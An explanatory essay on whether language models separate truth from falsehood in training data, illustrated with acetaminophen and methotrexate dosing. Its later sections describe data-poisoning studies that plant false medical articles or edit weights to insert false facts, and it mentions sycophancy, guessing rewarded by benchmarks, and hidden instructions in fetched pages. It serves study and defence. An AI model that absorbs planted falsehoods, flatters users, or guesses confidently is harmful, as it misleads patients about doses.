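# Can AI Language Models Separate Truth from Falsehood in Their Training Data, and What Follows When Lives Depend on the Answer?

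## What it means for a language model to tell true from false

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers train it on a huge collection of documents that mixes accurate statements with mistakes, fiction, outdated advice and deliberate lies, mostly without labels to tell them apart. People still ask these models factual questions, including some about drugs, symptoms and emergencies, and act on the answers. Whether a model can separate true statements from false ones depends on how training works and on what counts as true in a field like medicine, where accepted answers change.

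### One question, from document to decision

Someone with a toothache might ask how much acetaminophen an adult can safely take in a day. Acetaminophen, known as paracetamol outside the United States, is a common painkiller, and an overdose can cause liver failure and death. Reputable sources give different limits. The consumer page *Acetaminophen*, by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives a maximum of 4,000 mg in 24 hours for anyone aged 12 or over. A notice to clinicians in NEJM (2011) reported that Johnson & Johnson was cutting the maximum for its Extra-Strength Tylenol from 4,000 mg to 3,000 mg that year, in line with the advice of an FDA working group two years earlier. A Government of Canada (2016) leaflet gives 4,000 mg but warns that the safe amount may be lower for people who have liver disease or take three or more alcoholic drinks every day. Any of these texts may enter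 a training collection, along with forum posts, old package inserts and novels in which characters take pills.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, turns such documents into a predictor. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical weights to shrink this penalty, which does not depend on whether the text is true. If eighty of a hundred otherwise identical passages gave the maximum dose as 4,000 mg and twenty gave 3,000 mg, the model with the lowest average penalty would assign the two figures probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, even if the eighty were wrong. A model's stored knowledge is what it can state after training from its weights alone, without looking anything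 up. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (2026) describes the result of pretraining as broad knowledge together with the errors, biases and outdated information of the training text, up to a fixed cutoff date.

After pretraining, a language model simply continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant in post-training, using example conversations, ratings of its answers and rewards for the better ones. They can make truth a target at this stage, because a rater can mark a wrong dose as wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that post-training should produce a model that does not output confident falsehoods, except when someone has asked for fiction. But raters reward other things too. The *practical risk framework* warns of sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user, which matters when a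 user asks, "6,000 mg is fine, isn't it?"

Many assistants also look things up using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches documents in response to the question and the model writes its answer from them, often with citations. The search might return the 2011 notice, which gives 3,000 mg, while the model's stored knowledge favours 4,000 mg. This is a knowledge conflict, which can also occur between two fetched pages. A model shows source discernment if a reliable source changes its answer more than an unreliable one does. Separately, citation support is whether the linked page backs the sentence that cites it. Retrieval can go wrong at several stages, and Kalai and colleagues add that the usual way of scoring models still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing decisive.

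The person with the toothache sees one answer, even if the model's probabilities were split between several. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also well calibrated, but is of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Still, calibrated confidence allows a model to abstain sensibly, by declining to answer or outputting "I don't know" when its confidence is too low. How low is too low depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

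The reader then decides what to do. A correct answer of 4,000 mg can still mislead someone who is also taking a cold remedy, since hundreds of products contain the drug, according to the FDA, which advises against using two of them at once. Someone who has already taken too much needs to be told to get medical help or call a poison line immediately, rather than given a dose limit. Advice to wait until morning would be under-triage, meaning less urgent care than the patient's condition requires.

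### Hallucinations and learned falsehoods

Suppose the model answers 6,000 mg. Perhaps no document contained that figure, and the model produced it because it looks like a dose and fits the sentence. Such an answer is a hallucination, a plausible false statement that the model produces itself. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that, when asked for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation, gave three different wrong titles, none of which need have appeared in any document.

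Alternatively, the model may be repeating a figure of 6,000 mg from a careless web page, which makes it a learned falsehood. Many learned falsehoods began as correct statements. WHYY's *20 years of Tylenol warning labels* records that in 2011 the manufacturer withdrew its highly concentrated infant drops, which had been involved in accidental overdoses by parents, and moved to a single formula for all its children's products. A dosing chart in millilitres for the old drops was correct when it was written, but it gives the wrong amount of drug for the present bottle.

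Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the text the user supplied, and defines "factuality" as correctness judged by an outside authority. By these definitions, a model with training data up to September 2023 that is asked for the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games and answers Tokyo has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. Kalai and his co-authors call any plausible falsehood a hallucination, and treat errors copied from the training data as one cause among several. In medicine, *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) sorts inaccurate information by origin and reach: errors in clinical records, which mostly stay inside the health system; misinformation,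 which can spread widely; and hallucinations, which overlap with both when a model drafts clinical notes or patient leaflets. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026) reviews 21 sources but does not pool their numbers, partly because their definitions of hallucination varied.

Whether a model invented a figure or learned it from false documents affects the remedy, even though 6,000 mg is too much for a patient either way. Bang and colleagues point out that abstention prevents made-up content but adds no knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply knowledge that the model lacks. An invented figure may also be easier to detect because it may change from one attempt to the next, as the three dissertation titles did. A coherent error, which is a falsehood that many documents repeat in the same form, may not vary in this way, and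 the model may output it with high confidence every time.

Telling the two apart in a given case usually requires the training documents, which most developers do not fully disclose. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, could search the training text of the model OLMo 2 for medical reviews only because its developers had published it. For most commercial systems, outsiders have to infer where a false answer came from.

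### Four questions that run together

"Can the model tell true from false?" may mean any of four questions, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer another.

Researchers study whether training favours true claims over false ones through mathematical theory and through experiments in which they train a model on documents containing known falsehoods. In these experiments, they can control exactly which claims go in, how often, and whether the errors are consistent with one another or unrelated. But the documents are often artificial and the models small, so the results may not apply to commercial systems trained on the open web.

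Researchers can test whether a model internally marks claims as true or false by looking for a pattern in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a sentence, that differs between true sentences and false ones. Such a pattern would show that the information is present in the model, but not that it determines the model's output. The pattern might also track something that usually accompanies truth, such as how familiar a sentence is, rather than truth itself.

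Several methods directly test whether a model outputs the true claim: benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with reference answers), controlled tests with conflicting sources, physicians' grading of answers, and audits of public systems. Benchmark questions are usually tidy and complete, but real users may leave out important facts, as when someone asking about a toothache doesn't mention drinking wine every night. An audit tests the real product, but only as it was at the time.

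Only studies involving people can show whether decisions based on a model's answers turn out right. A trial can compare patients or clinicians who use a model with others who do not. Reports of harm from real life can establish that something happened, but not how often it happens, because nobody counts the conversations that went well.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A model might have activations that separate 4,000 mg from 6,000 mg and still output 6,000 mg, because post-training rewarded agreement with the user. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so a model can also give the true answer on a subject where pretraining did not favour it. Whether the answer is right does not settle whether the reader is harmed. A reader who gets the right limit can still overdose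 by taking two products that contain the same drug, and one who gets a wrong limit may check the packaging and come to no harm.

### Who decides what is true

Any study that scores a model needs reference answers. Researchers take them from official records such as drug labels, guidelines from professional societies, systematic reviews (studies that gather and appraise the existing research on one question), or panels of experts who write or grade the answers. Bang and colleagues concede that an outside standard of truth can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. They also found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark about common misconceptions.

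The correct answer to a medical question can depend on the date. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They collected more than 20,000 articles from an archive of biomedical papers and arranged them into 3,411 histories, each following one organisation's guidance on one topic through successive versions. They turned 721 differences between current and older versions into multiple-choice questions with five options: the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible wrong ones and "I don't know". Changing the year named in a question could make the superseded recommendation the right answer. Language models did much of the sorting, comparing and question-writing, and a separate model checked the work, so the reference answers may contain the same kind of errors the test was designed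 to detect.

Vladika and colleagues built a set of questions from the reviews of Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in systematic reviews. A language model turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three labels: supported, refuted, or not enough information. The question of whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children was labelled "not enough information" based on the 2011 review and "supported" based on the 2019 one. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the label changed at some point for 512 of them, or one in three. A physician and one of the researchers corrected those 512 items by hand. They also checked a random sample of 100 items from the full set and judged 92% of the labels correct. If that rate holds for the full set, a model with perfect medical knowledge would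 score only about 92%.

A common labelling mistake was to confuse "refuted" with "not enough information", and this also happens outside software, as with acetaminophen. The FDA consumer page reports no clear evidence that appropriate use in pregnancy harms the child's development. *Paracetamol (acetaminophen) use during pregnancy and autism risk*, a statement from FIGO, the international federation of gynaecologists and obstetricians, reports that the FDA began to change the drug's label in September 2025 while acknowledging that nobody had established a causal link to neurological conditions. The British and European regulators did not change their advice. The University of Illinois Chicago's *What do national and international health organizations say* quotes the president of the main American body of obstetricians, who rejected the federal claims about autism as scientifically unfounded.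 *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, June 2026) reports a further study that compared siblings with different exposure before birth, a design that holds much of the family background constant.

A benchmark that took its reference answer from one of these official texts could mark an answer false that a benchmark based on another would mark true. Researchers can leave out disputed questions to get cleaner scores, but then the test doesn't cover the cases where a reader may most need help.

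### Why an average is not enough

Even with perfect reference answers, the share of correct responses doesn't measure how much each error matters. For example, some cancer regimens require methotrexate daily, but patients with rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis or Crohn's disease must take it once a week. In *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), the British medicines regulator counted 11 reports, between January 2006 and July 2020, of serious toxicity in patients who had mistakenly taken the weekly drug every day. Some overdoses have been fatal. A model that learned "Methotrexate is taken daily" from an oncology text has not learned a falsehood in the ordinary sense, because the sentence is true of some cancer regimens. But if the model repeats it to a patient with rheumatoid arthritis, the result could be a fatal overdose.

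Suppose two models each score 99% on 1,000 drug questions, but one gets ten approval dates wrong and the other gets ten dosing intervals wrong. If a question makes up a share *f* of all questions, the model gets it wrong with probability *e*, and a wrong answer does harm *h*, then the error rate is the sum of *f* × *e* over all questions, and the expected harm is the sum of *f* × *e* × *h*. A model can therefore lower its error rate while increasing its expected harm.

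Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is. A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), observes that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for an elevator, and that overstating the elevator's capacity is more dangerous than understating it. Drug limits are similar. If the limit is 4,000 mg, an answer of 3,000 mg may leave someone in pain, whereas 6,000 mg may destroy their liver. An average score also hides who is affected by the errors. If a model's dosing advice fails mainly for people with liver disease, who are a small share of those asking, the overall score will barely fall.

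Abstaining doesn't remove the problem either, because failing to answer can also cause harm. "I don't know" is a reasonable reply to a question about an obscure drug interaction if the person can ask a pharmacist, but it could be as dangerous as a wrong answer for someone who has just swallowed thirty tablets.

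## What theory says a model can learn from text alone

A model that minimises the pretraining penalty matches the frequencies in its training text. Suppose a share *p*(*y*) of the documents in a collection complete a sentence with the value *y*, and the model gives that value a probability *q*(*y*). The average penalty is −Σ *p*(*y*) log *q*(*y*), which is smallest when *q*(*y*) equals *p*(*y*) for every value. Truth can therefore influence the result only through *p*, which depends on how often people write true things and how their mistakes are distributed.

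### One hundred documents

Suppose 100 training documents state a drug's maximum daily dose in sentences that are identical except for the number. Forty give the right value and 60 give a wrong one. If the 60 are spread evenly over 12 wrong values, each wrong value appears five times, and a fully trained model assigns a probability of 0.40 to the right value and 0.05 to each wrong one. If all 60 repeat the same wrong value, the model assigns 0.60 to that value and 0.40 to the right one. The right value is therefore the most probable in the first case but not in the second, even though both have the same number of wrong documents.

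The answer the user sees also depends on how the software picks from these probabilities. It may draw a value at random in proportion to them. Developers can also shift probability towards the most likely value by lowering a setting called the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, 0.5 squares each one and rescales them to add up to one, and a temperature near zero always selects the most likely value.

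| The sixty wrong documents | Right answers at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | Near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five for each of 12 values | 40% | 84% | 100% |
| All sixty for one value | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Transcendence*. If every source writes about every question equally often, a model that fits the text perfectly reproduces the average of its sources, so its average performance cannot exceed that of the best source. The model can beat the best source when sampled at a low temperature, which amounts to taking a vote among the sources. The researchers tested this by training small models on records of online chess games, limited to players below a certain rating. Near temperature zero, models trained only on players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 played at a level of about 1,500, presumably because weak players blunder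 in different ways. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data.

### When a vote among documents finds the truth

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended this to choices between more than two options, such as a choice of dose. Each voter then needs only to be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, even if that chance is well below half. In one of the paper's calculations, each voter has a 30% chance of choosing the right one of five options, and chances of 20%, 20%, 20% and 10% of choosing the wrong ones. The right option wins outright with a probability of 0.36 among 11 voters, 0.81 among 101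 and 0.98 among 301.

The theorem requires the voters' errors to be independent, and errors in documents often aren't. Sixty web pages that copied one misprinted dose amount to a single vote, so the second collection above might contain only 41 independent sources, of which 40 are right. A model that matches the frequencies in the text still gives the misprint a probability of 0.60. Developers try to remove duplicates, but a page that repeats the wrong number in different wording may remain.

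The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never communicate can still make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence or share the same assumptions. It also describes a problem with trying to rescue the theorem by treating the shared evidence as given. The remaining errors are then independent, but if the evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Sixty authors would be in this position if they each misread the same confusing label, or if they each correctly reported a guideline that has since changed.

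Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested a favourable case, in which sources make independent errors. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places and simulated authors who each had a random 20% of the facts right and random errors in the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small older model, on the simulated authors' writings. With 100 authors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but scored close to the authors' 20% when it drew answers in proportion to their probabilities. Abreu and colleagues caution that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote is not reliable in general.

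They also describe a way for truth to gain an advantage without independent errors. If people write mostly about what they understand, correct statements about a subject will outnumber mistaken ones, even if most people are wrong about it. With two sources, the condition is that the one more likely to be right about a question also tends to write more about it. Pharmacists write a great deal about drug doses, but people who believe in a useless remedy may write about it far more than the doctors who ignore it, so whether the condition holds probably varies by topic. Experiments that train models on contradictory documents can show how closely real training follows these idealised votes.

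### Why error-free data still produces errors

So far every value has appeared in many documents, but much of what people write appears only once. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a post reporting that a named person had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. No one can work out such a fact from a general rule, and if the post is missing from the training data, the fact probably is too. They proved that, for "arbitrary" facts like this, a calibrated model must produce falsehoods at a certain rate, even if every training document is true.

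Their proof relies on an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds and 200 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear exactly once, which *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls the monofact rate, estimates how often future text will state a fact absent from the training data. A calibrated model's probabilities match the frequencies of real text, so it gives about that much probability to statements it has never seen. Because it cannot tell which of these statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, almost all of that probability falls on false statements.

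In its simplest form the result holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies of real text. The third term is tiny when false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and the last, where *n* is the number of training documents, allows for chance in the sample. This form of the bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under weaker assumptions the bound becomes uninformative once the collection is large enough. More text may still not solve the problem, because the stronger form has no such limit and, as Kalai and Vempala note, in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the collection grows.

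### From producing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues generalised the theorem in their 2025 paper, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They compared producing a statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| the number in each. Half the items in an imaginary test come from error-free training text, and the other half are drawn at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test, by accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*| and rejecting it otherwise. Then:

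error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of test items it gets wrong. The quantity *δ*, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of training text that does.

The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it must give that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the share of errors it accepts cannot exceed the probability it puts on them. If it rejects valid statements, the training text puts probability on statements below the threshold, and when *δ* is small the model must put about as much there. Valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's share, because there are only |*V*| of them and each has a probability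 of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must fall on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because each kind of item makes up half the test.

The bound can be tight. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them, including the right one, and misjudges half the test. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

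Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling their probabilities by a common factor would lower the training penalty. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should have done so by the end of training. The argument doesn't depend on the model's architecture or on whether it produces text one word at a time.

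For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues also derived a bound that allows for questions and for "I don't know" as a valid reply. If *s* is the share of training examples that answer a question appearing only once, and *N* is the number of examples, then with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here |*E*| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. They summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The formula approaches that figure only with a great deal of data. For a perfectly calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. They also proved that some calibrated method achieves an error rate close to *s*, so no one could raise the bound much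 for arbitrary facts.

All of this assumes error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues expect real text to produce higher error rates, but they don't formally analyze copied mistakes. Such an analysis would have to cover cases like the 100 documents. A model that fits those documents perfectly gives a wrong dose in 60% of random draws, even though no fact is missing from the collection. These errors are learned falsehoods, whereas the theorem concerns hallucinations, which arise because the text lacks the relevant fact. More documents about the drug could fill a gap in the text, but they wouldn't reduce learned falsehoods if they repeated the same mistake.

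### Grading that teaches guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to output "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Suppose two models have each stored the answers to 70 of 100 four-option questions. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses at random and scores 77.5 on average, with no penalty for its 22.5 wrong answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, which uses a graded scale, may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing made-up details. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests therefore have a reason to make them guess, though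 how often current models do so has to be measured.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for an abstention. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, the expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is greater than zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*, so a model that maximises its score answers only above the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, which does not match its formula). At 0.9 the penalty is 9, and the guessing model above would fall from 77.5 points to −125, while the abstaining model would still score 70. Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties.

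Suppose a model answering the acetaminophen question gives 4,000 mg a probability of 0.8 and 3,000 mg a probability of 0.2. Under the 0.9 threshold, answering "4,000 mg" has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so the model should abstain. If its confidence were 0.95, the expected score would be 0.5 and it should answer. The model can also give a less specific answer. "Reputable sources give limits between 3,000 and 4,000 mg, so stay at the lower one unless a clinician advises otherwise" would be correct whichever figure the grader preferred, and more useful than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues allow for this by asking for the most useful response in which the model has at least the required confidence.

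If a wrong dosing interval for methotrexate does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the penalty for a wrong answer should be 99 and the confidence threshold 0.99. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms, which differ between questions, applications and groups of users, so they settle for explicit, if somewhat arbitrary, thresholds. Their scheme also treats abstention as harmless, which it is not in an emergency. If "I don't know" lost the model 5 points and the penalty for a wrong answer were 9, the model should answer whenever its confidence exceeded 0.4.

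### What the theory does not cover

Neither proof shows that hallucination is inevitable, despite the first paper's title. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and outputs "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The bound doesn't apply to this program because its output looks nothing like the text people write, so it is not calibrated in the required sense. Kalai and Vempala say post-training similarly lowers the hallucination rate but makes models less calibrated. They cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training based on rewards.

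The theorem about facts that appear once also has little bearing on the most common medical questions. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear repeatedly or that follow a rule, such as arithmetic. The adult dose limit for acetaminophen, for example, must appear in many documents. An interaction between two rare drugs, described in a single case report, is closer to what the theorem covers, although a model might infer something about it from related drugs, which would make the fact less arbitrary.

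When a model gets a common fact wrong, the error must have another cause. Models invent references to scientific articles even though most articles are mentioned in several places, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them all. Kalai and colleagues give an extreme example of an inadequate model, one that predicts each word from only the previous two. It cannot determine whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun it needs is too far back, so it gets at least half of such sentences wrong.

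The threshold rule has a more serious weakness for medicine, because it works only if the model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Pretraining calibrates that confidence to the text, which may be wrong. If 95 of 100 documents repeat the same wrong dose, a model that fits them perfectly has a confidence of 0.95 in that dose. The expected score for answering, calculated from that confidence, is 0.5, so the model answers under the rule, and the actual score is −9. A threshold of 0.99 would block this answer, but it would also block a correct dose that 95 of the documents supported. Thresholds can therefore filter out guesses, but they can't separate a widely repeated error from a widely repeated fact. To do that, a model would need other evidence, such as signs of which documents are reliable or knowledge that contradicts the wrong dose.

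## Experiments that train models on false documents

Language models learn rules as well as the frequencies in their training text, and a rule learned from one document can raise or lower the probability a model assigns to a claim in another. Researchers can test whether this favors true claims by training models on documents that contain falsehoods the researchers chose.

### Right and wrong solutions to the same problems

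Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training data, the errors were unrelated to one another. One wrong solution might simplify 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11, and the next would make a different kind of mistake. In another version, the errors were coherent, because the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type followed the same false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*.

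For each problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced, which came to 12 on average for scattered errors, and calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = *P*(correct) ÷ [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(wrong)]

The sum covers all 12 wrong solutions on the list. The collection contains one correct and one wrong solution to each problem, so a model that only reproduces frequencies gives the correct solution a share of 50%, whether it puts the other 50% on the one wrong solution in the collection or spreads it over all 12. A share above 50% therefore means that training favoured the correct solution beyond its frequency.

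Earlier studies mostly used a pairwise test, which counts how often a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. This test exaggerates how well a model separates truth from falsehood, because different wrong answers split the probability among themselves, as in the example of the 100 documents. If a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the rest evenly among 12 wrong ones, the correct solution is more probable in every comparison, even though the model has only matched the frequencies in its training data.

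With scattered errors, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model (parameters are the adjustable weights) had a share of 59.0%, nine points above the baseline. The same model scored 87.4% on the pairwise test, 37 points above chance. In a second collection, where each problem text had either a correct or a wrong solution, the share was 59.4%. With coherent errors, the correct rule had no advantage over an equally consistent false rule, and the share was 48.8%. Shorter text tends to get more probability, so Krestnikov also compared only solutions of equal length, which gave a share of 49.3%.

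Models smaller than 86 million parameters had shares below 50% on the first collection even when the errors were scattered. This probably reflects poor arithmetic more than a tendency towards falsehood. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions still put about a third of its probability on wrong ones.

Krestnikov also trained larger models and tested them on problems that were not in their training text. These runs included a third type of error, in which the last digit of a number in the problem determined the wrong answer, so a model could learn to predict the error. The table shows the correct solution's share, which would be about 50% if the models matched frequencies.

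| Wrong solutions in training | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Predictable from one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

Predictable errors lowered the probability of the correct solution below the baseline, but that solution was still about twice as likely as the specific wrong answer that the digit indicated. The remaining probability was on other wrong answers. Krestnikov could not determine whether these models had moved towards the false system or had only become less certain of the arithmetic.

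When the errors were coherent, the models favored the more common solution. If 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and at 80% this rose to 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. Scattered errors had less effect. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36% of the probability, or 31% when all the solutions had the same length, against a baseline of 20%.

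The first version of the paper relied on the pairwise test, and Krestnikov has withdrawn three of its claims: that the truth's advantage grows as the false system becomes more complicated, that it appears in models of every size, and that correct solutions do worse than chance against coherent errors. When the main experiment behind the first claim increased the number of competing false rules from one to two, success in the pairwise test rose from 47% to 79%, but the share barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The claim came from a theory about compression, in which a model can store one correct rule in less space than thousands of unrelated mistakes. Krestnikov now treats the theory as the motivation for the experiments, not as a result of them. In an exception to the finding on coherent errors, the correct version had a share of 55.6% when a single false rule altered only the first multiplication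 and left the rest of the solution correct.

A nine-point advantage in synthetic mathematics is weak evidence about medicine. Correct mathematical solutions share rules that a model can learn, whereas nobody can calculate one drug's dose limit from the limits of other drugs. Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by consistently swapping names in Wikipedia paragraphs so that, for example, France always became Japan. The models gave the true paragraph the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Random swaps allowed too many possible wrong versions to measure meaningfully, so the experiments don't show whether truth has any advantage over scattered errors in prose. The work also comes from one author without dedicated funding, and the models with over a billion parameters processed less than half of their training text. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

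### Small amounts of medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues published a test on a more realistic collection, the popular training dataset known as the Pile, in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes the test as a simulated attack in which the researchers planted false medical information in the collection. According to TechSpot, about 4.5% of the Pile's documents concerned the three medical topics the researchers chose. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one topic with false articles. Models trained on the altered text produced more misinformation about that topic and more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover.

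When the researchers reduced the false text to only 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information, TechSpot reports. Some of those errors would probably have occurred without the false articles, so the increase matters more than the total. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, calls the increase in the risk of medical harm significant.

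It is surprising that the false text had an effect when it made up only 0.001% of the collection. If each of the three topics accounted for 1.5% of the collection, the false text would be only about 0.07% of the material on its topic, and a model that matched frequencies across the whole topic would hardly change. The false articles may have had more influence because they made specific claims that few genuine documents address. For example, the team explored the false claim that surgeons can safely open the skull without anaesthesia, which few authors would think to deny.

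The most popular public benchmarks for medical models did not detect the altered models. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 article for clinicians, concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main signal of safety. It also argues that, for systems that fetch documents or act on a user's behalf, malicious instructions hidden in a fetched page are often a more pressing risk than false training data. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reported a similar problem when researchers altered a model's weights directly. They changed 1.1% of the weights to insert false biomedical facts, which they checked on a set of 1,025, while the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks.

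Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks the model's output instead of its training data. It compares medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from the altered models, according to NYU Langone, and it ran on consumer hardware. At that rate, 81 of every 1,000 harmful passages would still reach the reader. The check is also less useful if it often flags correct statements or if its database is out of date, because it would pass a superseded dose that the database still contained.

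### From a false answer to a wrong decision

These experiments mostly measured how models answer questions about the altered subject. But people also use models to write summaries and support decisions, where a learned falsehood may have an effect without appearing as a direct answer. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared direct answers with these other uses. They further trained eight existing models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text that included 1,000 false statements for each targeted country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained control models on the same text with the true capitals. In direct tests, the models trained on the false statements gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

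The researchers then used the same models in a guessing game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model, which has no access to the board, answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A program with a fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, so any change in its picks must come from the model's answers. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models.

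Even so, the false training harmed decisions more than those figures suggest. Accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points. The largest drop was with Google's Gemma 2, from 88.1% to 61.7%, although picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program may settle on a third city, so a mistake that looks unrelated to the planted falsehood can still result from it.

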